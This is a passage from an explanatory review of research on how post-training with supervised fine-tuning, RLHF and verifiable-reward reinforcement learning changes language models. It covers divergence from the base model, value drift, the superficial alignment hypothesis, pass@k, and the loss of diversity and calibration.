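KL(q‖start) = KL(q‖conditioned start) + ln(1 / 0.4)

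The last term depends only on the starting model's accuracy, which was 40 per cent, so it is 0.92 nats for every q. The other term is zero only if q keeps the original odds between A and B. If the teacher always answers B, that term is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the total is 2.30 nats. All three models score the same, so an accuracy test could not distinguish them.

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward doesn't train on the teacher's answers. At each step the model samples its own answers, and the update moves it towards its current distribution conditioned on the answer being right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if this process repeats and each update fits that conditioned distribution exactly, or with errors that shrink fast enough, the model converges to the always-right model closest to the base, among those it can represent. As β shrinks to zero, the solution of the penalised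 objective approaches the same model, but here no penalty is needed.

The proof also requires the set of distributions the model can represent to have a particular geometry, and for neural networks this set generally doesn't. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

The assumption about updates matters too, because real training takes small steps instead of fitting the filtered answers each time. In a simple version of the example, with one adjustable score per answer and very small gradient steps, A's score rises faster than B's because A is more common. When the model reaches 99 per cent accuracy, it answers A about 97 per cent of the time and B about 2 per cent. If training continues, it approaches always answering A, which is 1.20 nats from the start instead of 0.92. This is a small example of the crowding-out that Huang and colleagues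 describe. The model still ends much closer to its start than one that imitates the teacher who answers B, but it loses B, which it would keep under the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem also uses the divergence from the tuned model to the start, while the law about forgetting uses the divergence from the start to the tuned model. In the second direction, every always-right model in the table is infinitely far from the start, but real models keep a little probability on every answer. If the conditioned model and the imitator of B each left 1 per cent of their probability on the answers they avoid, in the original proportions, their divergences in this direction would be 2.09 and 3.82 nats. These numbers are quite different from those in the first direction, but the ranking is the same.

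### Most token predictions barely change

A model's total divergence from its base could come from slight changes at every token or large changes at a few. To examine this, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with those of two versions that other teams had trained with verifiable rewards. They made the comparison at each position in the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. One trained model followed the DAPO recipe, which has no KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints.

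One study compared the models' next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. This measure is the same whichever model comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average. More than 83 per cent of token positions showed almost no divergence under DAPO, and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. On average, the changes were largest at the beginning of a response, which sets the approach to the solution, with a smaller rise at the end.

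SFT on the same base model changed many more positions than RL did, with higher divergence throughout the response. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, and here training started from a true base model.

Where reinforcement learning did change the model's predictions, the new top token was usually one the base model already ranked highly. At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. Only about 5 per cent of the DAPO model's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

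To test whether these few positions account for the improvement, Meng and colleagues combined the two models. They generated solutions with the base model but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. They also did the reverse, generating solutions with the trained model and taking tokens from the base model at those points. The table gives results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The token counts are averages per response and exclude swaps that didn't change the token.

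| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's accuracy | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Trained model's accuracy | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Trained model's tokens needed to match it | 38 (3.9%) | 280 (7.8%) |
| Base model's tokens needed to erase the gain | 29 (5%) | 173 (10.1%) |

Swapping a few dozen tokens can turn a wrong solution from the base model into a correct one. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

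The experiment doesn't show that the base model could have found these tokens by itself, because the trained model supplied each one and comparing the two models determined where to use it. The distance between whole responses can still be large when few tokens change, since the divergences at those tokens add up.

Lin and colleagues found few shifted tokens even in chat models aligned with SFT alone, so sparse changes are not unique to reinforcement learning either. They counted changes in token rank, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Meng and colleagues. But the findings suggest that SFT for conversation may change a model more selectively than SFT for long mathematical reasoning.

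### Reinforcement learning that travels further

Training on a model's own responses doesn't guarantee a small change. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents RLRT, a variant of GRPO designed to push a model towards less predictable solutions. A second copy of the model sees a correct solution in advance. When the first copy solves the problem without that help, RLRT reinforces the model's own choices by giving extra weight to tokens to which the informed copy assigns lower probability.

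A comparison of ordinary GRPO and RLRT used Meng and colleagues' measure of change from the starting model, on 30 problems that the starting model rarely solved. GRPO stayed close to the starting model at most token positions, while RLRT produced large changes at many more. At those positions, about half of the RLRT model's top 20 tokens were also in the starting model's top 20. Tokens with a starting probability below 0.001 became the trained model's first choice more than ten times as often with RLRT as with GRPO.

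The extra movement went with better results. On the 2024 examination, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 10.4 per cent before training, 19.8 per cent after GRPO and 27.9 per cent after RLRT. Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics and did not check whether their models forgot more. Both methods train the model on its own responses, scored by an automatic check, yet they end at very different distances from the base model. RLRT changes how much credit each token gets, which the theorem in *RL's Razor* doesn't cover. The tendency to stay close therefore comes from plain policy-gradient training, and a developer can remove it by changing the method.

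### The dispute over sparse weight updates

Changes in a model's weights are distinct from changes in its outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning updates only a small part of a model's weights, while SFT updates nearly all of them. If so, this would be a simple explanation of why reinforcement learning preserves more of the base model.

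Shenfeld and colleagues found the same sparse updates in their own models but traced them to the number format. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update is smaller than half that gap, the weight rounds back to its old value. Reinforcement learning tends to make small updates, so many of them leave the weights unchanged.

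When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the weight updates were no longer sparse and performance was identical. The updates were also full-rank for every algorithm they tried, so reinforcement learning wasn't limited to changing the weights in a few directions.

This is strong evidence about their own runs, but it doesn't prove that rounding explains every case Mukherjee and colleagues studied. Still, the identical performance in float32 makes it hard to argue that leaving most weights untouched protects a model's abilities. Weight changes were also poor predictors of forgetting.

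### Which stage sets a model's stance on contested questions

The experiments so far use tasks with right answers, whereas RLHF mostly deals with questions that have none. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on contested topics such as immigration and abortion, from the base model through SFT and preference training.

They used base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT datasets were WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions and answers. After SFT, they trained the models on standard preference datasets with PPO, DPO or SimPO. The PPO runs count as full RLHF because they used a separately trained reward model and a KL penalty towards the SFT model.

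At checkpoints during training, each model answered 550 questions (50 on each of 11 topics) five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A model's stance is the average of these estimates, and its drift is the change in stance between two checkpoints.

SFT set most stances, and did so early in training. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach opinions, but training Llama 3 3B on either dataset changed its answers on immigration. WildChat raised the neutral share of answers by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's replies and often declined to take sides.

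Some of the early shift may come from the model learning to answer questions, which would change the mix of stances even if its opinions stayed the same. A base model may ramble or continue the question, even with the word "Response:" added to the prompt.

Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, then changed the supportive share by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
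|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this drift as minimal, which seems to understate the larger changes. SimPO's 18-point change on immigration is bigger than the 15 points that SFT on Alpaca produced on the same topic. DPO changed support only slightly, but the neutral share fell by 10 to 13 points, with most of that going to opposition on immigration and climate change. The results do support the weaker claim that standard preference data changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

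The preference data explains part of this. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers often take the same position and differ in style, so a model can learn little about positions from them. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answer was always preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged.

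PPO's result is consistent with its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But a penalty isn't the only thing that limits how far a model moves. DPO also uses a reference model, yet it moved the model furthest, while SimPO uses none and moved it much less. When the preferred answer was the opposing one, which the SFT model rarely gave, DPO moved the model only part of the way. The outcome depended on the algorithm, its settings, the contrast in the data and the answers the model already tended to give.

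Stance is also a much coarser measure than KL divergence, because two models can take the same positions in completely different words. *Value Drifts* shows which stage changed the models' opinions, but it could have missed a large change in style or confidence.

### From checkable rewards to RLHF and light SFT

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning stays close comes from pass-or-fail rewards. A learned reward model gives every answer its own score, so the theorem's main assumption no longer holds. In the four-answer example, if a reward model scores B slightly above A, the optimum without a KL penalty is to always answer B. That is 2.30 nats from the start, exactly as far as imitating the teacher who always answers B. Training therefore no longer leads toward the closest good model, although a model trained on its own responses can still approach the new optimum gradually and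 may stop well short of it.

Errors in a learned reward can also move the model further, and Lambert notes that preference training often relies on noisier data. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning against a learned reward moved a model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement. That finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reinforcement learning moves a model only as far as an improvement requires.

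The studies also start from different kinds of model. Shenfeld and colleagues use "base" for whichever model fine-tuning begins from, and their language model had already been post-trained as a chat model. Their divergences measure how far it moved from that chat model, and a run could have moved it towards its original base or away from it. Meng and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues started from true base models, but Meng's group studied mathematical reasoning and Bhatia's measured stances.

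*RL's Razor* tested SFT on a stronger model's answers across each task's training set. Light SFT makes fewer updates, which should limit how far it can move a model. But its examples usually come from people or other models, in a consistent style that may be far from the base model's. Even a thousand examples can be enough for a large change, as the chess experiment of Hewitt and colleagues showed.

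A fair comparison must also count the whole pipeline, because RLHF normally follows an SFT stage that is much larger than a light recipe. If SFT usually moves a model more than reinforcement learning does, critics of long pipelines may well be right that they leave a model further from its base than light SFT does. But the critics would be wrong about the main cause, which would be the pipeline's own supervised stage.

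None of these studies measures how far a light SFT version and an RLHF version of the same base model each diverge from it. The experiment would not be especially difficult, because Bhatia and colleagues say they will release their fine-tuned checkpoints, including models trained with SFT and then PPO. Another team could train the same base models on a thousand curated examples and compare all the versions with their base on the same prompts, measuring KL divergence in both directions, per token and per response.

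## Does post-training change only style, or also knowledge and reasoning?

The distance between a model and its base shows how much post-training changed the model, but not what it changed. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about what changed, and it is hard to test because Zhou and colleagues did not define knowledge, capabilities or format. Suppose a base model solves a mathematics problem once in 200 attempts, and nine times in ten after post-training. The base model already had the capability if a capability is anything a model can sometimes do, but post-training supplied it if a capability is something a model does reliably when asked. "Format" is also ambiguous, because writing out the working step by step is a way of laying out an answer but also makes the answer more likely to be right.

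Anyone testing the hypothesis has to choose a meaning for these words first, and the choice settles a good part of the result.

### Scores keep rising after style has settled

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a small number of examples should bring a model close to its best score on a task. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with up to 10,000 examples and no reinforcement learning, and tested them on standard benchmarks. The scores followed a power law,

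P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the model and the task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a is 19.5 and b is 7.66. The formula then gives about 36 per cent with 100 examples, 48 per cent with 1,000 and 62 per cent with 7,500.

The table shows how much a score rises, as a percentage of itself, when the number of examples grows tenfold.

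| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 35 | 59 | 52 |
| Questions that need two facts in turn | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Precise instructions, closely matched data | 21 | 28 | 26 |
| Precise instructions, loosely matched data | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Programming | 10 | 14 | 38 |

In mathematics, scores clearly keep rising beyond a thousand examples. In programming, whether they do depends on the base model. By the fitted formula, Llama 3 8B scored 33 per cent after 100 examples and gained little from more, while Llama 2 7B started from about 8 per cent and kept improving.

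A second experiment used 1,000 training examples each time but varied their content. Llama 3 8B answered 14.7 per cent of the school mathematics problems correctly after training on LIMA's examples, and 46.5 per cent after training on worked solutions. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the more accurate model's answers 0.24 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for any evidence about reasoning that comes from preference tests, including much of the evidence for light SFT.

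To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. The researchers also report that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, but this adds little because the correlations rest on four versions of each model. The error counts are more convincing, and they contradict the idea that supervised training teaches only format. They don't show whether the model learned new reasoning or became more reliable at reasoning it could already do, and the researchers allow for both.

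### Adding facts after pre-training

The same researchers tested whether a model can learn facts from after its pre-training. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's data ends and wrote two questions about each. One asked directly about the event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct and two-step questions, in that order.

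| | No new information | Fine-tuned on the events | Event placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 / 12 | 65 / 37 | 49 / 34 |
| Model first trained on two-step questions | 32 / 27 | 81 / 55 | 86 / 71 |

Fine-tuning used the direct questions themselves, so the first number in that column mostly measures memory. The two-step questions are a better test, and both models improved on them. Post-training can therefore add usable knowledge, even if developers mostly don't use it for that.

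Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning helps a model learn new facts, but their results only partly support this. Fine-tuning on the events raised two-step accuracy by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-trained model, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 questions. The reasoning-trained model just started higher. When the event was in the prompt, it gained 44 points and the base model gained 22, so it had mainly learned to use information it was given. Both models still made up details about the events, consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' findings on training with unfamiliar facts.

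### What the output layer alone can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated style from substance by which part of the network has to change. Most of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and the last layer, called the output layer, converts it into a score for every possible next token. Retraining only the output layer can change which words the model prefers, but not how it processes the text. They use the term "superficial knowledge" for whatever this retraining can recover.

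They trained an adjustment to the output layer of Llama 2's base model to match the next-token probabilities of the official chat version, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The table compares the result with two light methods: the URIAL prompt and fine-tuning on LIMA's examples. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last row.

| | Base | LIMA examples | URIAL prompt | New output layer | Official chat |
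|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Truthful and informative, 7B | 34 | 42 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| Truthful and informative, 13B | 23 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 71 |
| Harmful answers, 7B | 66 | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The new output layer recovered 53 per cent of the chat model's gain in mathematics at the smaller model size and 62 per cent at the larger. It recovered 94 and 67 per cent of the gain in truthfulness, and all of the improvement on harmful and toxic answers.

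A change of wording can improve a model's arithmetic because each word it writes depends on the words before it. If the output layer makes the model begin "To find the total cost" instead of jumping to a figure, the untouched layers work through the problem in steps. In one example, the adjusted model set out a bakery bill correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues take errors like this as a sign that the rest of the gain requires changes deeper in the network.

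A related test supports their view that much of the gain is style. They learned a similar adjustment from the 7B chat model, this time working from the base model's token scores, and applied it to both sizes. It raised the 7B base to 11.1 per cent in mathematics and the 13B base to 16.8. The larger model gained more, as one would expect if the adjustment mainly draws out ability that the larger base has more of.

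The comparison with LIMA and URIAL is uneven, though, because Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on about 3,100 questions from the same four benchmarks they used for testing. The output layer is also an arbitrary dividing line. Its more than 100 million parameters can store a good deal of information, and an ability that training this layer alone can't bring out may still have been present elsewhere in the base model.

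### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replace the undefined words with a length. A task consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ. Its complexity given a model is the length of the shortest such program when the program can use the model's parameters for free:

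C(task, δ | model) = min { length(program) : score(program with model) ≥ δ }

The amount of information a model holds about a task is how much the model reduces the task's complexity. A program that solved school mathematics from scratch would have to contain the rules of English and arithmetic. If a program that can call a base model needs only a few kilobytes, the base model must already contain nearly everything else. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks that are complex on their own become simple with a pre-trained model.

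This puts three familiar arguments for the hypothesis on one scale, because each corresponds to a kind of program:

- **Data.** The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers. The model itself compresses the examples, so their length is the supervised loss measured in bits, and examples close to what the model would write are cheap to store.
- **Adapters.** The program contains a small set of extra parameters, already trained, and attaches them to the model. Each parameter usually takes 16 bits.
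- **Prompts.** The program contains compressed instructions or sample answers and places them before each question.

The program is a Python script, and its length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. The work of selecting eight perfect examples from a million therefore adds nothing to the length, although LIMA's developers found that kind of selection laborious.

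Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that improve the performance of SmolLM3 3B and of Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. Prompts did best at such short lengths, and a prompting script takes about 3,700 bits, so the text of the prompt may have been under 700 bits. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. As the permitted length grew, the best programs changed from prompts to training examples and then to adapters.

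Reaching a model's best score could take far more bits. SmolLM3's base model kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model, which has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program in effect contained a fully fine-tuned copy.

The figure is an upper bound, so it doesn't mean that the model gained gigabytes of new knowledge. Nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist, and here one probably does. The fine-tuning dataset compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the same training could in principle produce the same copy at less than a thousandth of the length.

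### How post-training shortens the programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from different stages. The best GSM8K score they could reach with Olmo 3 7B was 1.1 per cent with random parameters and 67.6 per cent with pre-trained ones. Reaching the higher score with the pre-trained model took a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits had almost no effect on the score. They conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and post-training lets much shorter programs reach them.

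Post-training also raised the best score. For SmolLM3, it rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. Even fine-tuning the whole base model on 395,000 mathematics examples did not match the higher GSM8K score. But the post-training data for both model families included GSM8K's training problems and material built on the instruction test's rules, so the researchers also examined two other tasks. The pre-trained checkpoint also seems to come from before an intermediate training phase, which for SmolLM3 used another 3.2 trillion tokens, so some of the improvement may be due to that phase.

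They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the definition should include the target score. A task can require only a short program to reach 72 per cent but a very long one to reach 95, so finding that a few examples don't reach the maximum doesn't refute the hypothesis. Their own results agree with the earlier finding, because even their longest programs barely improved on 78.4 per cent for Olmo 3 32B. In practical terms for developers, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* is still right that a thousand examples leave a model's accuracy in mathematics well below what it could reach.

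They argue against Chen and colleagues by showing that retraining the output layer gives longer and less accurate programs than others they found. They see no reason to call knowledge deep just because a single layer can't extract it. This answers the claim that reasoning gains are not superficial, but Chen and colleagues' evidence that those gains involve more of the network still stands.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial under the new definition. This makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, so no single result could refute it. They also can't estimate how long a program would have to be to do these tasks without any model, so the claim that the tasks are complex to begin with is plausible but unmeasured.

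Program length also doesn't measure drift. An instruction to answer every request in Morse code takes only a few dozen bytes, but it would move a model's responses very far from the base model's.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

The results so far concern SFT or whole pipelines. For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, researchers have mostly fought the same dispute with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at the first while it loses the second:

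| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompt. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the base led by about 9 points at 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark. A model trained with the DAPO recipe led its base by almost 30 points at one attempt, and that lead also disappeared as attempts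 increased.

A model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the working for GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to show much. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions the base could already produce, but narrows the set of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

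The conclusion depends on treating a rare success as an ability, though a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct proof, so the boundary of a model's ability depends on how many attempts one allows.

### Sharpening the base model without training

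If reinforcement learning only concentrates a model on solutions it already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should work equally well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this by sampling from the "power distribution", which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α greater than 1 and rescales, so likely responses become more likely.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6, split equally over three continuations at 0.2 each. With α = 2, token-by-token sharpening gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it picks the second 69 per cent of the time. The power distribution squares the probability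 of each whole solution, which gives weights of 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it picks the first 57 per cent of the time. It favours openings that lead to one likely solution over those that lead to many unlikely ones.

Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing how probable the two versions are as a whole. The method needs no training, reward or answer key, but it generates a lot of text that it then discards. With three models of modest size, it came close to GRPO on the kind of mathematics GRPO had trained on and sometimes beat it on programming. It also kept its advantage across many attempts. *Power-SMC* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same target distribution, reports reaching similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

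So a large part of the measured gain on standard benchmarks is sharpening, but sharpening may not explain the gain on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares explanations of the gain from reinforcement learning on hard competition problems, and its subtitle calls that gain "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". This fits the token-swapping experiment of Meng and colleagues, in which a small number of the trained model's choices accounted for its advantage. Sampling that favors the base model's high-probability outputs would not necessarily produce those choices.

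### The 2026 replies

A model trained on its own attempts learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's range. It argues that a curriculum can help by giving the model outside structure that makes hard problems partly solvable, so that it earns rewards on problems where it previously earned none.

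*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the more fundamental reply, and probably the strongest. It argues that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already do, and that better steps combine into solutions the base could not produce. For example, if a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before.

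On this account, the two sides are partly describing the same change. Yue and colleagues' finding holds for the models they tested, and they claim it only for current methods. It does not establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general, particularly on problems that take many steps to solve.

### Reinforcement learning after false examples

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) separated what supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach by making the supervised examples wrong. They fine-tuned a small base model, OLMo-2-1B, on nearly 7,000 GSM8K solutions, into which they inserted errors copied from the model's own typical mistakes. They varied the type of error, its position, the share of bad examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong, which produced 361 versions of the model. They then trained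 each version with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, average accuracy was 43.6 per cent with clean examples and 13.8 per cent when every example was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60 per cent whether or not the SFT examples were corrupted. The worst version finished only 1.8 points below the one that started from clean data, and accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after reinforcement learning.

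They then removed almost all the reasoning, using three-line examples that contained an addition problem, its sum, and the sum repeated as the answer. Some of the sums were nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. SFT on eight of these false sums, followed by reinforcement learning on the real problems, led to 69.3 per cent, compared with 60.7 when starting from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0 when skipping SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. They suspect that long training on detailed solutions restricts what the model tries later.

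The evidence for the ranking of the starting points is weaker than the evidence for the recovery. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9 per cent, less than false sums did. False sums are unlikely to be more useful for training than correct ones, so the gap probably reflects variation between runs. The grader also accepted only answers in an exact format, which penalised the model that had seen no examples. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1 per cent, and the others were less than 10 points ahead. Much of the benefit of the examples was therefore greater reliability, including in writing answers in the format the grader accepted.

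The experiment covers only one small model and one easy benchmark, but it suggests that a tiny supervised set can prepare a base model for reinforcement learning but not replace it. The model performed much worse after training on thousands of correct solutions without reinforcement learning than after training on eight incorrect sums followed by reinforcement learning.

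## Does RLHF make a model's answers less varied and its confidence less accurate?

Post-training makes a model much more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but it can also make the model's answers less varied and its confidence a worse guide to whether they are correct. Supervised fine-tuning often reduces variety more than preference training does, so critics, who usually blame RLHF for both problems, are only partly right about variety. The evidence that post-training makes a model's confidence less accurate is fairly consistent, but few experiments show which stage is responsible.

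### Variety and calibration

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ. Suppose people repeatedly ask a model for a story about a shipwreck and one about a tax inspector. If each prompt gets its own story, unchanged every time, the model has no variety within prompts but still has some across them. If both stories always end at a wedding, it has lost some variety across prompts too. Mode collapse is when a model's answers concentrate on a few typical ones.

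A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it gives answers a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 in 100 of them should be right. Confidence can mean the probability of the answer's tokens or a figure the model writes in its response, and the two may differ.

The same training can make a model's answers less varied and its confidence less accurate. Suppose that, on a certain type of question, a model gives its first choice a probability of 60 per cent and its second choice 40 per cent, and those figures match how often each is right. If the model samples its answers, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. If it always gives its first choice, it is right 60 per cent of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of the first choice towards 100 per cent. At that point accuracy has risen by 8 points, but the answers no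 longer vary, and the model is 100 per cent confident in answers that are right 60 per cent of the time.

### SFT, best-of-n and RLHF on the same base model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods of making LLaMA 7B summarise Reddit posts: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF and best-of-16 sampling. For SFT, they fine-tuned the model on about 120,000 posts with summaries. For RLHF, they fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the SFT model against it using PPO with a KL penalty. For best-of-16, the SFT model wrote 16 summaries of each post and the reward model picked one. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with reference summaries.

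Best-of-16 wrote the best summaries, followed by RLHF and then SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. All three did worse on news by similar margins, so RLHF beat SFT there because its summaries were better overall, not because it transferred better. Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction-following models that another team had built from LLaMA 7B. RLHF did best on every test set, and its score fell much less than SFT's on the least familiar requests, which asked for several linked steps.

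The result for news depends on GPT-4's judgement, so two people also judged 25 examples from each test set as a check. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 per cent of the time and the SFT summary 8 per cent of the time. The two people preferred each method's summary to the reference 30 per cent of the time. Their sample is too small to overturn the finding, but it doesn't confirm it.

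To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, and measured differences in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. RLHF reduced both measures substantially within prompts. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference. They repeated the experiment with five sizes of another base model, OPT. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, where higher means more varied:

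| | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, within a prompt | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Difference in meaning, within a prompt | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Distinct word sequences, across prompts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At this size, RLHF greatly reduces variety among answers to the same prompt but does not reduce it across prompts. Smaller OPT models and LLaMA did lose variety across prompts, though mostly only a little. Kirk and colleagues call this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across prompts, which is a strong claim for such a small effect.

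They also tried to recover variety by raising the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to as much as 1. The summaries for each prompt became even less varied and generally got worse. In theory a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, so these runs probably ended some way from the optimum. Developers therefore can't rely on the penalty to protect variety.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. They also didn't measure the base model's variety, so their experiment can't show how much of it SFT had already removed.

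### The model that favoured 97

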